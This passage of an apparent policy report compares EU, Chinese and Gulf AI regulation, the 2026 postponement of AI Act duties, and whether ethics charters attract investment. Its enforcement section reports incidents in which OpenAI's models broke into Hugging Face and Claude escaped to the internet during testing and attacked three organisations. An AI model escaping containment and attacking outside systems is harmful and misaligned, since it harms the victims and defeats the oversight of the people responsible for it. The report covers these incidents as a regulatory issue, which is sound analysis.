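The link between ethics charter and law is much clearer in the EU than in China, whose binding rules draw little on its ethics principles. The officials who drafted the EU's AI Act named the 2019 ethics guidelines as a source. The Act became law in 2024, with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. In July 2026, the EU postponed by 16 months the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software and credit scoring, six days before they were due to begin.

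### The expert group and its red lines

The European Commission appointed the expert group in June 2018. It had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger counted only four ethicists among them. His list of red lines, which became "critical concerns" in the published guidelines, covered lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand and control.

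Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, gave a similar account. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, she recalled that industry members had played down the risks of AI. She attributed the removal of the term "red lines" to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The group also dropped a section on the long-term risks of AI systems becoming extremely intelligent. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) wrote that he had worked with Metzinger on passages missing from the final version and shared his disappointment. All three critics were on the losing side, so the industry members might describe the negotiations differently.

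Metzinger also made a wider charge against companies. Times Higher Education reported his speech to university leaders that April, in which he accused companies of cultivating ethical debates "in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. He nevertheless called the guidelines the best in the world. In 2021 he told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre that Silicon Valley and China would often outpace Europe, and that ethically trustworthy technology could be Europe's selling point. The best-known critic of the guidelines therefore accepted the branding argument for them, but objected that the technology did not yet deserve to be called trustworthy.

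The later history of his three red lines gives his charge mixed support. Industry members did weaken the charter, but the law that followed is stricter than the charter on social scoring. In a second report in June 2019, the same expert group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act now bans social scoring by companies as well as governments. The Act does not cover military uses, including weapons. It also does not ban AI that people cannot control, but it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a 2025 code of practice lists loss of control as one of them.

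### From checklist to law

The guidelines ended with a draft checklist, which the Commission tested with more than 350 organisations in the second half of 2019. The expert group published a revised version in July 2020. A company could answer its questions in private and ignore the result, much as it can with Singapore's AI Verify.

Ursula von der Leyen had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission president, but in February 2020 she delivered a consultation document. Two ethicists from the expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission proposed the bill in April 2021, two years after the guidelines.

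In its explanation of the bill, the Commission said the minimum requirements for high-risk systems were derived from the guidelines. To show that the requirements were practicable, it cited the 350 organisations in the pilot and argued that many careful companies already met them. This is strong evidence that the guidelines were a step towards law. The Act also drew on EU product safety law, which long predates the guidelines, for its system of technical standards, certificates and market inspectors.

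Recital 27, one of the AI Act's introductory paragraphs, lists the guidelines' seven requirements, calls them "non-binding ethical principles" and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The Act's articles determine which of them became legal duties.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main duties in the AI Act | What the Act leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design the system so that people can supervise and stop it (Article 14) | Systems that are not high-risk |
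| Technical robustness and safety | Manage risks; ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) | Systems that are not high-risk |
| Privacy and data governance | Control the quality of training data (Article 10) | Privacy, which data protection law covers |
| Transparency | Give instructions to the organisations using the system; tell people about chatbots and deepfakes (Articles 13 and 50) | Most other uses of AI |
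| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Check training data for bias; some users must assess effects on rights (Articles 10 and 27) | Any general duty to be fair |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost none; voluntary codes (Article 95) | Nearly everything |
| Accountability | Keep records and run a quality management system, with fines for breaches (Articles 12, 17 and 99) | Compensation for victims |

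The AI Act did least for environmental well-being, although it requires developers of general-purpose models to record the models' energy use. It turned fairness into a duty to look for bias. The maker of a CV-sorting program will have to check its data for bias and correct any it finds, but the Act sets no maximum gap between the shares of men and women the program recommends. People who suffer discrimination must still rely mainly on older equality laws.

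The guidelines addressed everyone who builds or uses AI but had no legal force, whereas these articles are legally binding and most apply only to high-risk systems.

### Risk levels, regulators and fines

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* web page. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet to build face databases. High-risk systems include exam scoring, credit scoring and the AI in surgical robots. Chatbots and generators of synthetic media mainly face disclosure requirements. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces no new requirements.

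General-purpose models have separate rules. Developers must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. They have further duties for models that could cause harm on a very large scale, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this group.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models, and national authorities supervise most other AI. The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office sole authority over systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions apply to police, border control, courts and some financial services. If a small German company builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, a German authority will supervise the tool.

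A banned practice can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for most other breaches, including those by model developers, is €15 million or 3 percent. For giving regulators false information, it is €7.5 million or 1 percent. Small companies face whichever amount is lower, so one with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €1.4 million for a banned practice.

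| Provision | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Notices about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Hidden marks in AI content, for generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
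| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for standalone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk stage. His 2024 report on competitiveness had been influential in Brussels. The Commission proposed a delay that November in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

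The Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Official Journal published it on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), and it entered into force three days later.

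The regulation's recitals give two main reasons for the delay. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that show companies how to comply, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a national contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Governments were late in preparing to enforce the law and then cited their lateness as a reason to postpone it. The missing standards are a better reason, similar to the one Singapore gives for not making immature tests compulsory.

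Other changes have little to do with standards. Companies must still support the learning of staff who work with AI, but they no longer have to ensure that those staff understand it sufficiently. The Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, which now falls under the machinery rules. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to those rules by August 2028. Simplified paperwork for small firms is now also available to somewhat larger ones.

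Some of the amendments are stricter. The ban on sexual deepfakes covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented. It applies to "nudification" apps, and to general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can now enter business premises, seal records and impose daily penalties. It must publish its decisions and name the companies, which Gulf regulators rarely do.

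A rule on older systems may matter more than the delay. The Act's high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market on the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarifies that once one unit has been lawfully sold by then, this exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a CV-sorting program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are unchanged. The postponement gives developers 16 more months to qualify products for the exemption.

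### The arguments over delay

The arguments for delay were mostly about cost. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports German chancellor Friedrich Merz's argument that too much regulation was impeding industrial uses of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European Parliament, defended the changes as help for start-ups. Large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time. Banks, which use AI for credit scoring, welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

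This argument is strongest for companies that wanted to comply and had no standard to follow. It is weaker for duties that need no standard, which the Omnibus also postponed, such as keeping records or telling people that a high-risk system was used in a decision about them.

Rights groups saw the change as a retreat. When the Commission published its plans in November 2025, 127 organisations signed a statement against them and against a parallel bill that would loosen data protection. Their most concrete worry about the AI Act was that people would have to wait longer for protection from systems already in use. An applicant whom a program wrongly rejects in early 2027 can use data protection and equality law, but the Act will not have required the program's maker to test for bias or keep the records that might prove it.

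Critics won some changes. The Commission had wanted to end the public registration of systems that have a sensitive use but that their developers judge not to be high-risk. It had also wanted to replace companies' duty to train staff with encouragement from governments. The EU's data protection authorities advised against both proposals. The final law still requires registration, but with fewer details, and it keeps a weaker version of the training duty.

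The legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus from the opposite direction in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU merely gave itself more time. That is largely true of the duties, which look much the same as before for recruitment or credit software. But for systems that reach the market before December 2027 and never change significantly, the delay could become a permanent exemption.

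### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty.

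In the most serious case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and, in a similar incident, Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their models under control and said the EU could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him calling the AI Act "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because the high-risk duties were still more than a year away.

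In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). By 6 December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, though, the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

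The Commission may not have a case, because the Act exempts research and both companies were still testing when the incidents happened. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest this. If the exemption holds, a developer could lose control of a model and let it attack other companies without breaching any duty under the Act. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this dispute, which concerns the danger in Metzinger's third red line, AI that people cannot control.

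The Commission was still writing part of its procedure that month. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. Officials evidently expect long cases. The Omnibus also requires adequate resources for the AI Office but sets no amount and leaves the funding to the annual budget, which makes these resources an instalment cost in Quek's sense.

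Several research and advocacy groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders in November to use every power in the Act, up to fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Saudi badges and AI Verify share this weakness, but the EU can fine a company for giving a false answer.

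By early December the Commission had fined nobody under the Act, and no fine by a national authority was widely known. European regulators have, however, penalised AI companies under data protection law. The Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of face photos from the internet, €30.5 million in 2024. Italy's authority fined the company behind the Replika companion chatbot €5 million in 2025.

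| Track | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of 2019 and checklist of 2020 | 2, voluntary tool or certificate | A self-assessment with no consequences |
| Bans and disclosure duties | 4, rule binding companies | In force, with fines available |
| General-purpose models | 4, rule binding companies | Requests for information; investigations in preparation |
| High-risk systems | 4 from December 2027 | Enacted but postponed |
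| Data protection law applied to AI | 5, penalties actually applied | Fines under a law older than the guidelines |

The EU is at step 4 for AI-specific rules. China, which has suspended and removed services under its own AI rules, is at step 5, although the EU's law covers more kinds of harm and allows much larger fines.

### Pressure on rules already enacted

The Commission publicly refused a pause in July 2025 but proposed one four months later, after complaints from large companies and Draghi, which suggests that business pressure mattered. The unfinished standards were also a real problem, and the Commission's first draft was consistent with that concern, since it delayed the duties until the standards were ready, with a final deadline. But missing standards cannot explain the weaker training duty or the lighter paperwork, which both respond to complaints about cost.

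The pressure came mainly from companies already operating in Europe. In the worked example of investors who prefer light rules, a government spares the foreign companies it hopes to attract. The EU did nearly the opposite with general-purpose models, whose leading developers are American. It kept the date for enforcing the developers' duties and then started questioning the companies. The relief went to the makers and users of high-risk systems, including European banks and manufacturers with influence over their own governments. American sellers of recruitment software also benefit, but Merz was not defending them.

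It also proved much harder to loosen a law than to neglect a charter. Passing the delay took eight months and votes by two institutions, and opponents obtained concessions. The UAE needed no vote to leave its data protection law without detailed regulations.

In Fearon's terms, the AI Act tied the EU's hands, but the lawmakers who passed it could also loosen its duties, most easily before they took effect. Once companies have paid to comply, some will want their competitors to pay too, so a further delay will have less support. Investors and citizens should therefore trust a duty that already applies more than one with a distant start date. The high-risk duties will face the same pressure for delay until December 2027. If the standards are ready by then, a second postponement would be much harder to explain by anything except cost.

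## Whether charters bring investment

The UAE Government lists new investment among the expected results of its ethics charter, while European companies warned that the AI Act would drive investment away. AI investment in the UAE has grown quickly since the charter came out in July 2024, but so has AI investment worldwide, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the charter caused it.

### What a proof would need

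To test whether a charter brings investment, a researcher would need figures on AI investment before and after its publication, both for the country that published it and for similar countries without one. If investment rises from 100 to 160 in a country with a charter and from 100 to 150 in a neighbour without one, the charter might explain 10 of the extra 60. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if investment would have grown by the same amount in both countries without the charter.

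No published study appears to have compared AI ethics charters with investment figures. Tidjon and Khomh called China and Canada favourable for investment because their AI readiness scores had risen, but did not check this against investment data.

A study of whether charters bring investment would be hard to do well. A government that publishes a charter often announces a strategy, a state fund and a data-centre plan at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Countries with no AI policy are also becoming rarer, and many of them are too poor to compare with Singapore or the UAE.

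A few huge deals also distort the totals. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), mega-deals made up about 73 percent of the value of AI investment worldwide. In its European data for 2025, IT infrastructure took 65 percent of AI venture capital, but a single entry accounted for most of that, and the share fell to 28 percent for EU members alone. An entry that large could easily hide a charter's effect on investment or be mistaken for it.

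An experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could show fund managers descriptions of invented countries, some with a charter and some without, and ask where they would invest. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons did something similar with the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, and found that a country's rank affected professional investors' opinions. Such an experiment would measure opinions rather than actual investments, but a charter that did not change even opinions would be unlikely to attract money.

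### Evidence from privacy law and business rankings

The closest causal evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that passed in April 2016 and took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture capital deals for start-ups in the EU with deals for those elsewhere, before and after those dates. The data came from the commercial databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, a press release from INFORMS, which publishes the journal that later printed the study.

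A study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) found that EU start-ups received fewer deals and less money after the law took effect, relative to start-ups in the United States and the rest of the world. A press release on PR Newswire put the reductions at 26.1 percent in the number of monthly deals and 33.8 percent in the average amount per deal. If both figures hold, EU start-ups raised about half of what they would have raised otherwise. The estimates vary between versions of the study, and AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reported a drop of 36 percent.

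Two details suggest that the law was at least part of the cause. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports larger effects on newer companies, companies that work with data, and companies that sell to consumers, all of which the law should affect most. It also reports that investors reacted much less between 2016 and 2018, when the law had passed but companies did not yet have to obey it, even though it allowed fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Companies likewise do not have to obey a charter without fines until a government turns it into law.

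The study covers only about a year after the law took effect. Its comparison can also exaggerate the loss, because an investor who moves a deal from Berlin to Boston lowers the EU figure and raises the American one. The researchers acknowledge support from Data Catalyst, a group that used the results to argue about US privacy legislation.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, separated American investors from European ones. A graph in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows American investors' monthly deals in American start-ups rising from 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the EU's privacy law, while their deals in EU start-ups fell from about 80 to 50. If their EU deals had grown as fast as their American ones, there would have been 140. The law cannot explain the whole gap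 of 90, because the comparison begins two years before it passed and the American boom had other causes. European investors also made fewer deals in American start-ups, which is hard to attribute to the cost of European privacy rules.

In the revised version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also report that American investors became less likely to lead a funding round for an EU start-up or to fund one alone. A lead investor examines the company and negotiates terms for the other investors, so European start-ups may have lost expertise as well as money.

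Doing Business offers a more encouraging precedent for governments that hope to attract capital by looking well regulated. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Ease of Doing Business* (2015), Adrian Corcoran and Robert Gillanders found that countries with a better rank received more foreign direct investment, or investment that gives a foreign company lasting influence over a business. But the ease of trading across borders accounted for most of the relationship, which held for middle-income countries but not for sub-Saharan Africa or the rich countries of the OECD.

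In a 2011 World Bank paper, Dinuk Jayasuriya tested whether countries that improve their rank then receive more investment, which is closer to the question about charters. Among developing countries, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Both studies used a ranking that the Bank later abandoned because staff had altered some of the data. If customs procedures matter to investors and a better rank does little for a poor country, an ethics charter that changes no procedures should do even less to attract investment.

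The AI Act is too recent for a comparable test. Its duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and if investors behave as they did with the GDPR, most of the reaction will come after that. A study that found no effect in 2026 would therefore not show that the Act is harmless to investment, and a study that found a large effect would have to rule out other changes in AI since ChatGPT's release as the cause.

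### What the large deals required

In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, for $1.5 billion and took a seat on its board. Microsoft (2024) described a binding agreement between the two companies, written in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. G42 also agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The UAE published its ethics charter three months later, so the charter could not have attracted this investment.

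The other large deals also came with conditions.

| Deal | What the parties announced | Conditions on record |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, April 2024 | $1.5 billion stake | Binding assurance agreement; move to Microsoft's cloud |
| UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, May 2025 | 5 gigawatts of data centres, with nuclear, solar and gas power | American security standards; customer checks; capacity reserved for American and approved cloud companies; Emirati investment in the United States |
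| Nvidia and the Saudi company Humain, May 2025 | 18,000 advanced chips, the first of several hundred thousand | American export controls |
| Chip approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for each company | Security and reporting requirements, which the United States monitors |

Energy and capital were as important as security. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) notes that the full Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Few countries could offer that much electricity to one project. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, so the state supplies much of the capital itself.

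The Americans also wanted something in return. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents the campus as a way to spread American technology, and its *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promises to make Emirati investment in the United States easier. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

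None of these announcements names the UAE charter, the Saudi principles or any other national AI ethics charter. Microsoft's November 2025 post explaining why it would spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029 does not name one either, although a long passage is about trust. Brad Smith, the company's president, called the investment "critical to meet the demand here for the use of AI", according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*.

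The UAE's advertising to Americans is stronger evidence, because the government had good reason to mention the charter in it. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists the commitments meant to give American policymakers confidence. The list omits the ethics charter but includes the assurance agreement, a system for tracking chips, and Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on economic security that the UAE signed in January 2026.

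This evidence is limited because the page addresses officials who worry about chips reaching China, and a page for hospitals buying diagnostic software might well mention ethics. Most of the contracts are also secret. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* was still suggesting that the Commerce Department publish its requirements for the two companies.

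The Microsoft agreement does address ethics, under the name of responsible AI. According to Microsoft, it requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on responsible AI, data protection, cybersecurity, export controls and checks on customers. So even when an investor asked for commitments on responsible AI, it did not rely on the host country's principles.

### Why the assurances bind more than a charter

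A charter is a government's promise to no one in particular, whereas the companies gave their assurances to the American government, which has its own reasons to check them. If the companies break them, it can respond, for example by refusing the next shipment of chips. G42 cannot easily replace those chips and needs new ones every few years, so the American government can still use this threat after the first delivery.

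The agreements also include commitments that outsiders can verify. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments for Emirati organisations that acquire controlled technology. Auditors can count the chips in a building and check who has access to them, but they cannot audit a principle such as "the irreplaceable value of human judgment".

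In Fearon's terms, the UAE both sank costs and tied its hands. Moving G42's platform to an American cloud and cutting ties with Chinese suppliers would be expensive to reverse, and Washington could punish a later breach under its export rules. Like the states in the illustrative example, which gain by accepting an enforceable duty, the Emirati side accepted one. But it owes that duty to Washington, and the duty protects American technology, so it does not help an Emirati whose loan application is rejected by a biased program.

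The assurances may weaken with time. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into the A:5 category of its export rules, which is for its most trusted partners. If this allows more chips to be exported without individual approval, Washington will have fewer chances to impose conditions. The chip-tracking system that G42 is testing is already voluntary, as the American under secretary of state Jacob Helberg acknowledged when he praised it, so a company can abandon it when it no longer needs the goodwill.

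### The draft Saudi hub law

Saudi Arabia has also considered reassuring foreign companies by letting them operate under their own countries' laws. CST (2025), the Saudi communications regulator, consulted on a draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025. The draft concerns data centres and contains no rules on how AI systems should behave. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes three kinds of hub.

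- In a private hub, a foreign government would host its own data, with immunities for its staff and premises that it agrees with Saudi Arabia by treaty.
- In an extended hub, a foreign company would operate under foreign law, and its government would guarantee that it complies.
- In a virtual hub, a service provider would choose the law of a customer's home country to govern that customer's data. That country's courts would have exclusive jurisdiction.

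A French hospital could in principle store its records in Riyadh under French and EU law. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expected this to help cooperation with Europe because the EU's privacy and AI rules could apply inside the hub.

The protection has exceptions. Saudi authorities could act against data in a virtual hub if they reasonably thought that hosting it might harm the Kingdom or interfere in another state's affairs. The Council of Ministers could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty. The law's protections would then last 120 days so that customers could move their data. A foreign bank might accept these terms, but a newspaper that stores its correspondence with Saudi dissidents should not.

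In Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*, the Dubai consultant Jade Masri predicted that the law would cut compliance costs, and therefore the cost of capital. Stephen Beard of the property firm Knight Frank called it "optically a fantastic move" but asked who decides the law in Saudi Arabia. He said developers want a higher return because of the wider risks.

Beard's question also applies to any charter. More Saudi principles will not reassure an investor who doubts that Saudi courts would restrain the government. Foreign courts might, and the government tacitly admits this in its draft.

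As far as the public record shows, the law has still not come into force. The international law firm CMS describes it as an unenacted draft in its guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and DGA Group's July 2026 list of new Saudi instruments does not include it. Nvidia announced its first sale to Humain the same week the consultation closed. The United States had just scrapped a rule restricting chip exports, and that decision mattered more to the deal than the unfinished Saudi law did.

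### The war with Iran

The Gulf states had long advertised themselves as safe places for business. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named the Abu Dhabi campus as a possible target in a video.

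Six people familiar with the plans for the campus told Reuters that the UAE was revising them. The campus was to occupy a single ten-square-mile site near an air base that hosts American troops, but it will now probably become a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

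No companies are known to have left the Gulf. The first gigawatt, the $30 billion Stargate UAE, is still under construction. Reuters expected 200 megawatts of it this year, while the UAE Embassy promises 500 on its page. In June speakers told a forum that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). In September the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors and was continuing with more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. That month the Saudi technology minister was in Silicon Valley. Arab News summarized his offer to AI companies in the headline *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026), which did not mention ethics or regulation.

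The war therefore changed where and how the Gulf states build, and probably what they will pay. Nobody has published a figure for the extra cost. Firms may also be staying because they have already spent so much, in which case the war will lead them to start fewer new projects.

### How much money went where

The figures that governments quote for AI investment measure different things. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports a €200 billion target for the EU's InvestAI programme, which combines public and private money, most of it not yet spent. Saudi Arabia's national strategy aims to attract about $20 billion in data and AI investment by 2030. The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge to its partnership with the United States is money leaving the country. Singapore's 2024 budget set aside more than S$1 billion of public money over five years for AI computing, skills and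 industry.

Private investment is a fifth measure. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* put it at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China for 2024. These figures count money that investors put into AI companies but not what companies spend on their own data centres, so they leave out most of the spending of a firm like Alibaba.

Announced spending by a single large company on data centres and cloud computing is easier to compare. The table shows one example from each place.

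| Place | Company and period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Microsoft, 2023–2029 | $10.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Singapore | Amazon, 2024–2028 | $9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Germany, in the EU | Microsoft, 2024–2025 | €3.2 billion (about $3.4 billion) | $1.7 billion |
| China | Alibaba, 2025–2027 | 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) | $17 billion |

The first row excludes Microsoft's stake in G42 and its running costs in the UAE. Alibaba is spending in its home market, so its plan is weak evidence about attracting foreign investment. The other three amounts are similar, although the three places regulate AI very differently. Microsoft announced the German plan in February 2024, two months after EU lawmakers agreed on the main terms of the AI Act. The four examples do not suggest that a charter or a strict law matters more to investors than customers, power and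 land. They also can't show that rules don't matter, since Germany might have received much more without the Act.

Microsoft's figures also show that its spending in the UAE, excluding its stake in G42, averages about $1.9 billion a year up to 2025 and $2.0 billion a year from 2026. The charter appeared in the middle of the first period, so this rough comparison would probably show a large effect on later plans, but it would not show a small one.

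### Companies that say rules matter

Companies often say that regulation affects where they invest. The World Bank's *Global Investment Competitiveness Report 2017/2018* surveyed 754 executives of multinational companies with investments in developing countries. More than four-fifths rated the legal and regulatory environment important or critically important, about as many as for political stability and more than for low taxes. The results cover all industries and law in general, but they suggest that investors consider more than costs.

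Investors in AI make the same point. In mid-2025 more than thirty founders and venture investors signed an open letter against parts of the AI Act. They feared a "fragmented, unpredictable regulatory environment" that would discourage investment, according to Vestbee, a platform for start-ups and investors. The signatories wanted lighter rules and had an interest in exaggerating the danger, but governments can reduce unpredictability without weakening anyone's protection. Repeated changes to the Act's starting dates add to that unpredictability.

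A charter could help companies plan if it came with definitions and a timetable for legislation, but most of the charters contain neither. A recruitment company could not work out from the UAE's twelve principles whether it will need a licence in 2028, but it could from a Cabinet notice with a date in it.

Microsoft gives the most direct support for the view that trust attracts money. In its 2025 post, it says that work on trust "may seem peripheral to some" but is centrally important. It defines trust between nations as clear rules and agreements, with effective systems for checking compliance. Microsoft had met such conditions to get the export licences it needed to ship its most advanced chips. Its security commitment therefore affected investment, because the investment would have been illegal otherwise.

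There is less evidence that trusted testing attracts investment. Singapore argues that companies prefer places where they can prove that their AI is safe, and 16 specialist testing firms joined its 2025 pilot. But the firms that Singapore accredits must commit to doing business there, so their presence does not show that the scheme attracted them. Better evidence would come from asking companies that use AI, such as banks and hospital groups, whether they moved a project to Singapore because it could be tested there, and checking their answers against the dates they chose the site.
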